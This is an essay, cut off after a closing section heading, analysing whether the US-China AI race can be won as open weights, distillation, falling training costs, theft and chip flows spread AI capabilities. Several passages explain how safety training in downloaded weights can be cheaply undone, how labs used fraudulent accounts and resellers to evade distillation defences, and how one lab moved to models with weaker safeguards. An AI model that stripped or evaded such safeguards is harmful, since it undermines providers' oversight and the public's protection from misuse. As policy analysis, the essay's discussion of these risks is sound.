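# Can the US-China AI race be won once dangerous capabilities are widely available?

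## The argument and what winning the race would mean

The "AI race" usually means the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. Many politicians and company heads, most of them American, describe it as a contest with a finish line that one of the two countries will cross first. They use this description to argue for lighter regulation of AI companies, faster construction of data centres, and limits on the chips that American firms may sell to China. Critics have raised several objections to the description. One is that if anyone with suitable hardware can download a model that would help them break into a power grid or make a pathogen, a country that finishes first has beaten one rival but remains exposed to everyone else. The strength of that objection depends on how far such capabilities have spread and on what people mean by "winning", which they rarely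 specify.

### Weights, the frontier and dangerous capabilities

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training the model on huge amounts of data. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, keep the weights of their best models and sell access through their own services. Because these models are closed, the companies can monitor what customers ask for, refuse some requests and cut off abusers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without Moonshot seeing how they use it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *China has all but caught up* (2026) that running such a model locally takes large-scale hardware. The users able to do so are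 therefore mainly governments, companies and well-funded groups rather than individuals with laptops.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time. Two gaps behind it matter, and people often confuse them. A country's lead is the time by which its best models are ahead of its rival's. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. The United States could hold a long lead over China even if an American company released the weights of a model that was the best only months earlier for anyone to use.

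A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both name bioweapons and cyberweapons as red lines in their voluntary safety commitments. Such abilities rarely come separately from useful ones. For example, a model that can find software flaws for a company to fix can also find the same flaws for a thief.

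### How the rivalry became a race

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer, traces American fear of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles took notice at once, as did people with a commercial interest. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people do. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

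The idea that the race has a finish line became popular later. According to Transformer, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it became a popular belief in the Biden administration's policy circles that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got there first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. The technology analyst Paul Triolo points out in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised the idea of such an advantage years earlier, while comparing open with closed AI development. Bostrom was not writing about a contest between great powers.

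In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites this recommendation alongside statements by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

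On the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones using a small fraction of the computing power people had thought necessary. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

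*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) studies how people talked about DeepSeek in the following months. It compares US government texts, the Chinese state outlet Xinhuanet, the American forum Reddit and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu. Much of the talk concerned the Nvidia H800, a chip Nvidia had built to reduced specifications so that it could be sold in China under US export controls. DeepSeek had trained R1 on it. American officials took DeepSeek's use of the chip as proof that the controls leaked and needed tightening, while Xinhuanet's writers took it as proof that the blockade had failed. Engineers on Zhihu cheered, but noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, which had fallen so far in a single day that the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

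Liu and Widder infer a loop from this, in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions that people later cite as evidence of a race. They conclude that the race is not a fact that the commentary describes, which goes further than their evidence. Comparing four bodies of text can show that two governments drew opposite lessons from one chip, but not how far ahead either country is. The same loop could occur just as easily if one country really were ahead.

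Trump kept the race at the centre of policy. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". In September 2026 Amodei said that the industry should put the brakes on development so safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day that the United States is ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the same slogan in capitals, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan is meaningless until someone explains what winning AI consists of.

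### Four meanings of winning

In the most ambitious sense, winning means **dominance**, where one country reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and uses it to put itself permanently beyond challenge. According to Amadori and colleagues, advocates of this view expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that progress compounds and even a small lead keeps growing. They expect the leader to use its better AI to build weapons and defences strong enough to easily neutralise an opponent, including its nuclear forces, and then to shut down every other AI programme by force or threat. For this to happen, every step has to work, the operators must keep control of the superintelligence, which many researchers doubt they could, and the rival must not intervene in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues observe that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher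 whose 2024 essay did much to spread this view, seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war.

A **durable lead** is a less demanding goal. The rival survives with its weapons and laboratories but never catches up. Amodei has written of a coalition of democracies that turns its superiority in AI into a lasting advantage, and Amadori and colleagues quote his name for the hoped-for result, an "eternal 1991". Such a lead requires an advantage that the leader can renew at least as fast as the follower can copy it. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the race frame but concede that countries have held leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, enormous investment and know-how that nobody has fully written down. Knowledge about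 AI models, however, spreads through published papers, the services that companies sell and researchers who change jobs.

Often, though, people who talk about winning mean only an **edge**: more economic output or a better army than the other side at a given time. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest "wins". Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes a test in which a targeting team of 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that the United States had used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An edge requires good AI and, at least as much, organisations able to use it. A country can have an edge even if its rival also has AI, and can lose it and regain it. Arbel and Tokson think an American edge is worth having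 but no different in kind from a lead in any other globally competitive industry.

The last meaning is **adoption**. David Sacks, while White House AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", where the stack is everything from chips to models and software. The Action Plan similarly states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. To win in this sense, a country needs foreigners to choose its products, so it has to make them available abroad. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls this a "platform race" and describes it as a game with no final round. It says the United States is investing mostly in secrecy, denial and reaching benchmarks first, while China increasingly competes on platforms and practical innovation.

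These meanings lead to different policies. A government that seeks dominance will keep advanced chips away from China, as Anthropic has urged. Sacks, who wanted adoption, argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than a China that learns to make its own. Rendall and colleagues cite the repeated loosening of export controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing to superintelligence. That seems right, and an administration that mainly wants the world to buy American technology would have little reason to behave that way.

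### The argument in premises

Dispersal means the spread of capabilities so widely that no government controls who has them. The argument from dispersal can be stated as the following chain of premises.

1. To win the race, a country needs exclusive control of whatever makes AI powerful or dangerous.
2. Dangerous capabilities have already spread to many states, firms and individuals.
3. No government can take those capabilities back.
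4. Therefore neither the United States nor China can make itself secure by finishing first.

The claim about exclusive control is conceptual, so its truth depends on how one defines winning and can't be settled by measurement. The claim that dangerous capabilities have spread is empirical, and whether it is true can change over time. In 2025 Triolo reported that Anthropic had apparently tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 for national security risks and judged that they posed none. On that evidence, the strongest open-weight models of early 2025 did not yet support the claim, and anyone who makes it today needs results from newer models.

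The claim that nobody can take the capabilities back is also empirical, and it depends partly on technology and partly on politics. Marcus responds to the idea of banning open models with "Good luck with that," arguing that they would survive on the dark web and in countries without a ban. His argument is persuasive for weights that people have already downloaded, but it doesn't apply to a model that a company has trained and not yet released.

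| Winning as | Does it need exclusive control? | What dispersal does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes, of superintelligence | Little so far, since nobody can download a superintelligence. It defeats dominance only if the decisive capability also gets out before the leader can use it |
| A durable lead | Yes, of something rivals cannot copy | Erodes a lead in models; leaves a lead in chip-making largely alone |
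| An edge | No | Narrows it and adds new attackers, without cancelling it |
| Adoption | No, it needs wide access | Helps whichever country's models people download |

The argument as it stands has a gap. Its opening premise covers what makes AI "powerful or dangerous", but those are different things. A model a year behind the frontier may be good enough to help a criminal group attack hospitals without giving anyone power over a state that has the frontier model. The argument also moves from a premise about victory to a conclusion about security, but a country could gain an edge, or win the world's customers, and be less safe than before. *counter considerations on ai arms races*, a forum essay, argues more generally that a country can gain power over its rival through an arms race while both end up poorer or less safe.

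The argument is stronger if it starts from the premise that the reason to want victory is safety from what others could do with AI. Exclusive control is then a condition of being safe rather than a definition of winning. On this version of the argument, a country could still win in the sense of gaining an edge or market share, but neither would give voters the safety they were promised. Dominance might, but only in an extreme version. Arbel and Tokson think that a lasting military victory over China would mean conquering it, threatening it into permanent subordination, or destroying its ability to do AI research and then monitoring it continually. If the weights of a dangerous model are on machines all over the world, monitoring China is not enough, and the winner would have to watch everyone who owns a large computer, including its own citizens.

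### Who has argued it

Several writers have said that nobody can win, mostly for other reasons. Marcus wrote in the week after the Kimi K3 announcement that the United States is not going to "win" the AI war. He argues that companies building language models in roughly the same way have no lasting technical advantage, so they end up roughly tied and undercut each other's prices, as he had predicted in January 2025. He proposes making AI a global public good through an international research organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

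Triolo's reasons are geopolitical. He and the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin wrote *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, which MIT Technology Review published on 21 January 2025. They attribute American confidence to an early advantage in advanced chips and faith that more computing power would keep producing better models. In the Cairo Review, Triolo argues that the attempt to hold China back has cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and blocked cooperation on safety. He also fears that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, if it believed American firms were about to reach AGI.

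Triolo and Marcus both recommend wider access to AI models, which is an odd priority for someone whose main worry is that dangerous capabilities have already spread. Triolo wants the whole industry to move to open models because he thinks secrecy leads to dangerous misjudgement. Marcus wants governments to ban closed AI and require companies to share their weights with accredited scientists.

Arbel and Tokson come closest to this argument. They say that AI competition has no finish line comparable to planting a flag on the Moon in the space race. They also argue that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its competitors too, and they warn that military AI could reach rogue states and non-state actors, much as nuclear weapons technology reached Pakistan and North Korea. But they give the spread to such actors only one sentence, as a future harm from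 racing, and focus mainly on how racing undermines safety. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Kahl argues that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

Späth, writing for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, accepts that AI capabilities spread but still sees a race between the United States and China. He argues that most countries can get all the AI their strategy requires from open models, which close the gap to the frontier within months. He calls this the rubber-band dynamic. He considers the contest between the two superpowers "genuinely first-past-the-post", because superiority in frontier models, computing power and talent helps decide who leads the world. But open models that help second-tier states catch up will also help the slower superpower. Späth's position therefore holds only if the last few months of capability, which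 open models have not yet matched, are worth far more to a superpower than everything before them.

### Is China racing?

A separate objection is that only the US is racing. This objection and the argument from dispersal are independent, though easy to confuse. If China has no interest in superintelligence and its companies publish strong models to win customers and goodwill, there is no race to lose, but dangerous capabilities still spread.

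Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, has made this objection most forcefully. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, the top leadership had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government instead promoted the use of AI throughout the economy. Elsewhere, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

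The planning documents support his view. Yi-Ling Liu, his co-author on another paper, reports in Transformer that AI+, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. On general AI, the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths". Kyle Chan of Brookings, which published *China is running multiple AI races*, thinks scarce chips and policy have both pushed Chinese developers to compete on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. The difference was still visible in September 2026, when *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described Chinese officials as intent on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

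Funding is weaker evidence of a company's ambition. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. But Kimi K3 came from the same less well-funded Chinese industry, and Marcus judged it largely on a par with the best American models, so a small budget evidently does not show that a company is aiming low.

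Chinese companies have also changed what they say about their aims. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established firms explicitly pursuing superintelligence. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in AI that improves itself. Anthropic had already said that its Mythos model was edging closer to self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) surveyed Chinese statements in November and found laboratory heads discussing self-improvement openly. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

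The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carried a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Party regards the whole subject as an American fantasy, and it makes the 2025 picture of sceptical advisers look out of date. However, the warning does not set out a programme for building anything, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers take it as the journal's own view.

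On this evidence, the objection still holds for the Chinese state but has weakened considerably for Chinese companies. It could also stop holding for the state. Rendall and colleagues point out that if Washington keeps insisting that a race is on, a China that is not racing today may feel compelled to start. A serious state effort would probably appear first in computing power, because Beijing would have to concentrate its scarce advanced chips in a few organizations. In 2026, Transformer reported no concerted move to do so.

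## How AI capabilities spread beyond the country that builds them

Whether or not China is racing, AI capabilities developed in one country keep spreading to others. Sometimes a developer publishes a model's weights. A competitor can copy some of a closed model's capabilities by training on its answers, and a thief can steal the whole model. Even without any of this, other developers can build something comparable later and for less money, using published research and whatever chips they can get. These routes spread different things to different people, so blocking one may do little to stop the others.

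### Publication of weights

Releasing open-weight models spreads AI capabilities faster and more completely than any other legal channel. Anyone who downloads one has the full trained system on the day of its release and pays only for the hardware to run it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models "come with no undo button". The developer can delete the file from its own website, but by then other people have identical copies that they can share.

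Companies police their closed models with monitoring and account bans, but these do not work on open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines or rented ones. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a complete picture of where open models have gone. Download counts from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, capture only part of it.

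Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo them with further training. Özcan and colleagues say that this takes little money or effort. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Companies that run closed models also use separate programs to screen requests and answers, but a person running downloaded weights can leave those programs out.

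Licences are a poor substitute for these controls. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but they were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that monitoring after release is difficult and asks developers to focus on precautions before release.

A model can also improve after its release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that users had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, with the largest gains among small models. A safety test on the day of release therefore gives only a lower bound on what people will eventually be able to do with a model.

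AI capabilities spread between the US and China in both directions. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Meta's Llama. Meinhardt and colleagues report that by late 2025 more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful open models of their own, and that 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers, including those at companies, now work with Chinese models about as much as Chinese researchers do.

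The main limit on this channel is that somebody has to decide to publish. If a company stops releasing its best models, its future ones won't spread this way, but those already released still can.

### Distillation

Distillation lets others copy some, but not all, of a model's capabilities even when its developer keeps the weights private. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers. Helen Toner, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), traces the method to Google researchers who devised it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. Large developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series. The dispute is over companies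 distilling competitors' models without permission.

The student's developer can use the teacher at several points in training. *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes teachers that write new training material, supply step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate, and remove errors from existing data. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts at hard problems, so that training rewards the good ones. Strong graders become more valuable as tasks get harder. Any model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after a full conversion to another programming language.

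In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told the House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models and had found "new, obfuscated methods" of evading OpenAI's defences, Taipei Times (2026) reported. The memo also accused other Chinese developers and university laboratories, according to *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (The Deep View, 2026).

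Anthropic followed eleven days later with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude, its family of models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had gone through resellers. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators, alleging that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories on a much larger scale.

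| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
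| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given; bought transcripts from data vendors |

Some of the traffic in these figures served customers as well as training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. As a result, Anthropic, an American company, received login details for a Russian government database.

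CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. CNAS says that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples thought to have gone into DeepSeek's R1. The factor is actually about 8 to 21, or roughly one order of magnitude. DeepSeek, one of the three companies involved, also accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, or under 4 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length.

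It is harder to establish how much distillation contributes to the strength of Chinese models than to show that it happens. In September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which calls distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. Toner had told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers could follow so closely, and that assuming otherwise would lead to bad policy, because Chinese engineers are innovative.

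Some of the advisory's claims are open to question. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. It also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made the same accusation in July, but Anthropic's September report gives it limited support. The report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, and the vast majority of the Moonshot traffic it breaks down went to Opus, a less capable line of models.

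Measuring how much distillation helps would require training the same model twice, once with distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data to attempt it. Chinese models do best at coding and science, which may be the easiest abilities to extract, but a company short of money would also work on those first, so their strengths don't settle the question either. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP is alarmed about the practice but warns that a narrowing gap does not prove that distillation narrowed it. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market would be unlikely to persist with distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That is a fair point, but distillation is cheap, so it could be well worth the money to these companies without being the reason they are close to the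 frontier.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic sells the product it says others are copying, and it campaigns for export controls. A Fudan University commentary attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially its open models. But the core of the allegation is probably true, because Anthropic used technical records to trace some of the accounts to named researchers and senior staff, and Google and OpenAI have reported similar activity.

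Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation. Developers who use it still need a base model, engineers who can run the rest of the training, and chips. According to ASIS International's summary, an April 2026 White House memo claimed only that distilled products "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

A developer also cannot train its model on answers that the model it is copying refuses to give. Kimi K3 did much worse at exploiting software flaws than its general test scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers such refusals as a possible explanation, since Anthropic blocks advanced requests of that kind. Zhipu's reported behaviour is consistent with this. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up when safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude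 model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Refusals therefore protect a capability only as well as the weakest safeguards among companies with comparable models.

However, a model that refuses dangerous questions can still pass on some dangerous abilities through distillation. In its experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either subject, apparently because general reasoning ability carries over. Distillation does not transfer the teacher's safeguards, so the student may gain a good part of a dangerous ability without the refusals, though it may lack the most specialised skills.

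Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, works quickly. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was distilling from Anthropic's models, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. CNAS notes that other Chinese developers can then distil freely from a Chinese model that has already absorbed American capabilities. If that model's developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them.

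### Falling costs

Even if every company kept its weights secret and blocked distillation, capabilities would still spread, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with a simple model. An investment of *i* dollars buys an amount of computing H(*i*), which depends on how much computing chips deliver per dollar. That computing yields performance *p* = A(H(*i*)), where A stands for the efficiency of the training algorithms. Both H and A improve over time, so the same money buys better performance every year.

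This improvement has two consequences. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that the same budget can train a better model. The company with the largest budget therefore reaches each new capability first. A medium-sized company can afford the same capability later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the leader has more advanced ones. A capability can therefore spread to everyone without the leader's advantage shrinking.

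The access effect is easy to put into numbers. If costs fall by a factor of r each year, then:

cost after t years = initial cost ÷ r^t

Take, purely for illustration, a capability that costs $100 million to train today, with costs falling threefold a year. After two years it costs $100 million ÷ 9, or about $11 million. After four years it costs $100 million ÷ 81, or about $1.2 million. The result depends heavily on r:

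| Yearly fall in cost (illustrative) | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $25 million | $6.3 million |
| Threefold | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| 3.6-fold | $7.7 million | $600,000 |

A threefold yearly fall in training cost is close to, but slightly slower than, what researchers have measured. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year. Two specific cases give similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall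 of about 3.2-fold a year.

All these measurements predate 2024 and most concern image recognition, so applying them to the language models of 2026 involves some guesswork. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. This much faster decline doesn't belong in the formula above because it concerns the cost of using a model that has already been trained, but that cost matters to anyone who has downloaded one.

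The formula leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts. It also assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms, but frontier companies increasingly keep theirs secret, so costs may fall more slowly for outsiders. Meanwhile, the leading companies keep spending more. OpenAI's training costs rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million at most for GPT-4 three years later, when each dollar also bought more computing.

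Two exceptions work against the leader. First, performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending no longer brings a meaningful advantage. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, followers will eventually catch up. Second, some abilities may never have been expensive to develop. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons.

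Falling costs alone spread AI capabilities slowly. If costs fall threefold each year, a capability that costs $100 million today will take more than four years to fall to $1 million. Open models have followed closed ones much faster than that, because well-funded laboratories can train and publish a model without waiting for the cost to drop. Falling costs matter most to people who could never have paid $100 million, and would keep widening their access even if every laboratory stopped publishing models.

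### Theft of weights and secrets

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets all of its capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Toner says the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive, and describes getting it out of a company unnoticed as "non-trivial but possible". In a 2024 study, the research organisation RAND found many areas where frontier companies could improve their security immediately, but said that resisting the most sophisticated attackers would take years of investment.

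Toner cites three thefts from the AI industry, none of which involved a frontier model's weights. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. Stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to Taiwan's TSMC, but a buyer could feed much of Mercor's data straight into a model.

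The lack of any publicly known theft of frontier weights is weak reassurance, since a government that had stolen a model would have every reason to hide the theft. It would also have reason not to share the model, so theft by a rival state could immediately end a country's lead while leaving only two countries with the capability. A criminal group might not keep the model to itself, and Pilz and colleagues list terrorist organisations as well as states among the possible thieves.

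### Published research and the movement of researchers

Much of a model's quality comes from ideas that can each be explained in a few sentences. Toner calls the unpublished ones algorithmic secrets and says that researchers often carry them between companies and countries when they change jobs. These moves have become more important as companies publish less. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues write that by 2023, efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who switched companies.

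By contrast, Chinese developers now publish a great deal. The "mixture of experts" design has spread widely. It saves computing by using only part of a model on each piece of text. The French company Mistral used it in an open model called Mixtral. DeepSeek then produced a particularly effective version, and many Chinese developers have since adopted the design because they are short of chips. Free software brings similar savings to anyone who installs it. One program, vLLM, lets the same hardware handle two to four times as many requests to a language model.

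A published paper can reach every laboratory in the world on the day it appears, but it gives the reader less than a set of model weights does. The reader still has to find the data, train the model and solve the practical problems the paper leaves out. Someone who has done this work before is more useful than the paper, but few people have. Publication therefore mostly helps organisations that are already good at building models, so it affects the gap between the United States and China more than it affects what a small group of criminals can do.

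### Chips

Chips don't transfer AI capabilities by themselves, but a developer needs them to build a model from published ideas, train a student model on a teacher model's answers, or run downloaded weights for many users. Chinese companies have obtained chips legally, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. CNAS says they also smuggle chips, use Chinese-made ones, and rent computing abroad. Renting lets a company use machines in another country over the internet, so no chip has to cross the Chinese border.

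In July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot, among other things, of having "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and of using such machines in Thailand, probably to train its models (Quartz, 2026). The GB300 is one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, and the United States restricts its export. According to *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* (The Standard), an official said in February that DeepSeek had also trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. China rejected the accusations as smears. They remain allegations, and the US Commerce Department is formally investigating whether Chinese companies are obtaining advanced American chips (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

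Model weights can be copied, but each chip does a fixed amount of work in one place, so a smuggler who wants twice the computing power must move twice the hardware. This is why CNAS can describe Chinese smuggling and still say that export controls have left China with a "large and growing deficit" in computing power.

Distillation eases the shortage of chips because American data centres produce the training data. Anthropic argues, however, that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it as well as ordinary training. Both claims can be true if distillation reduces the number of chips a laboratory needs, but not to near zero.

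Restricting chips may also encourage AI capabilities to spread in other ways. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied public language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy moves, especially the export controls, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. Even the Chinese increase amounts to only one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and the timing alone is not enough to establish that the controls caused it. Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese scientists turned more towards methods for running AI with less computing power. Once published, these methods help anyone with limited hardware.

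### What stays behind

Large computing fleets do not spread through any of these channels. A person who downloads a model can run only as many copies as their hardware allows, which may be one. A company with several data centres can run huge numbers of copies at once, or run them faster. Pilz and colleagues point out that this could keep a leader's defences effective even against attackers whose models are nearly as good. OpenAI, which wants government support for building data centres, has told congressional leaders that America's lead "will matter only if the United States can deploy AI".

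Unreleased models mostly stay in the country that builds them. Outsiders cannot download them or distill them, since distillation requires querying the model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Someone could still steal an unreleased model, or a researcher could leave with the ideas behind it. Companies are using unreleased models to speed up their own research, according to Toner, so a model can add to its developer's lead before outsiders can copy it.

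Skill in using a model is harder to assess. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but only after someone had directed it to a network and given it a way in. Skill is probably the least durable of these advantages, since each generation of models can do more without expert help.

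## How far dangerous capabilities have spread

Open-weight models that can carry out parts of a cyberattack are already on public websites, so dangerous capabilities have spread widely if that means only that the weights are available. There is less evidence that people with little training can use those weights to do serious damage, or that somebody has already done such damage. That evidence also differs greatly between cyberattacks and biological weapons.

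### The lag in general ability

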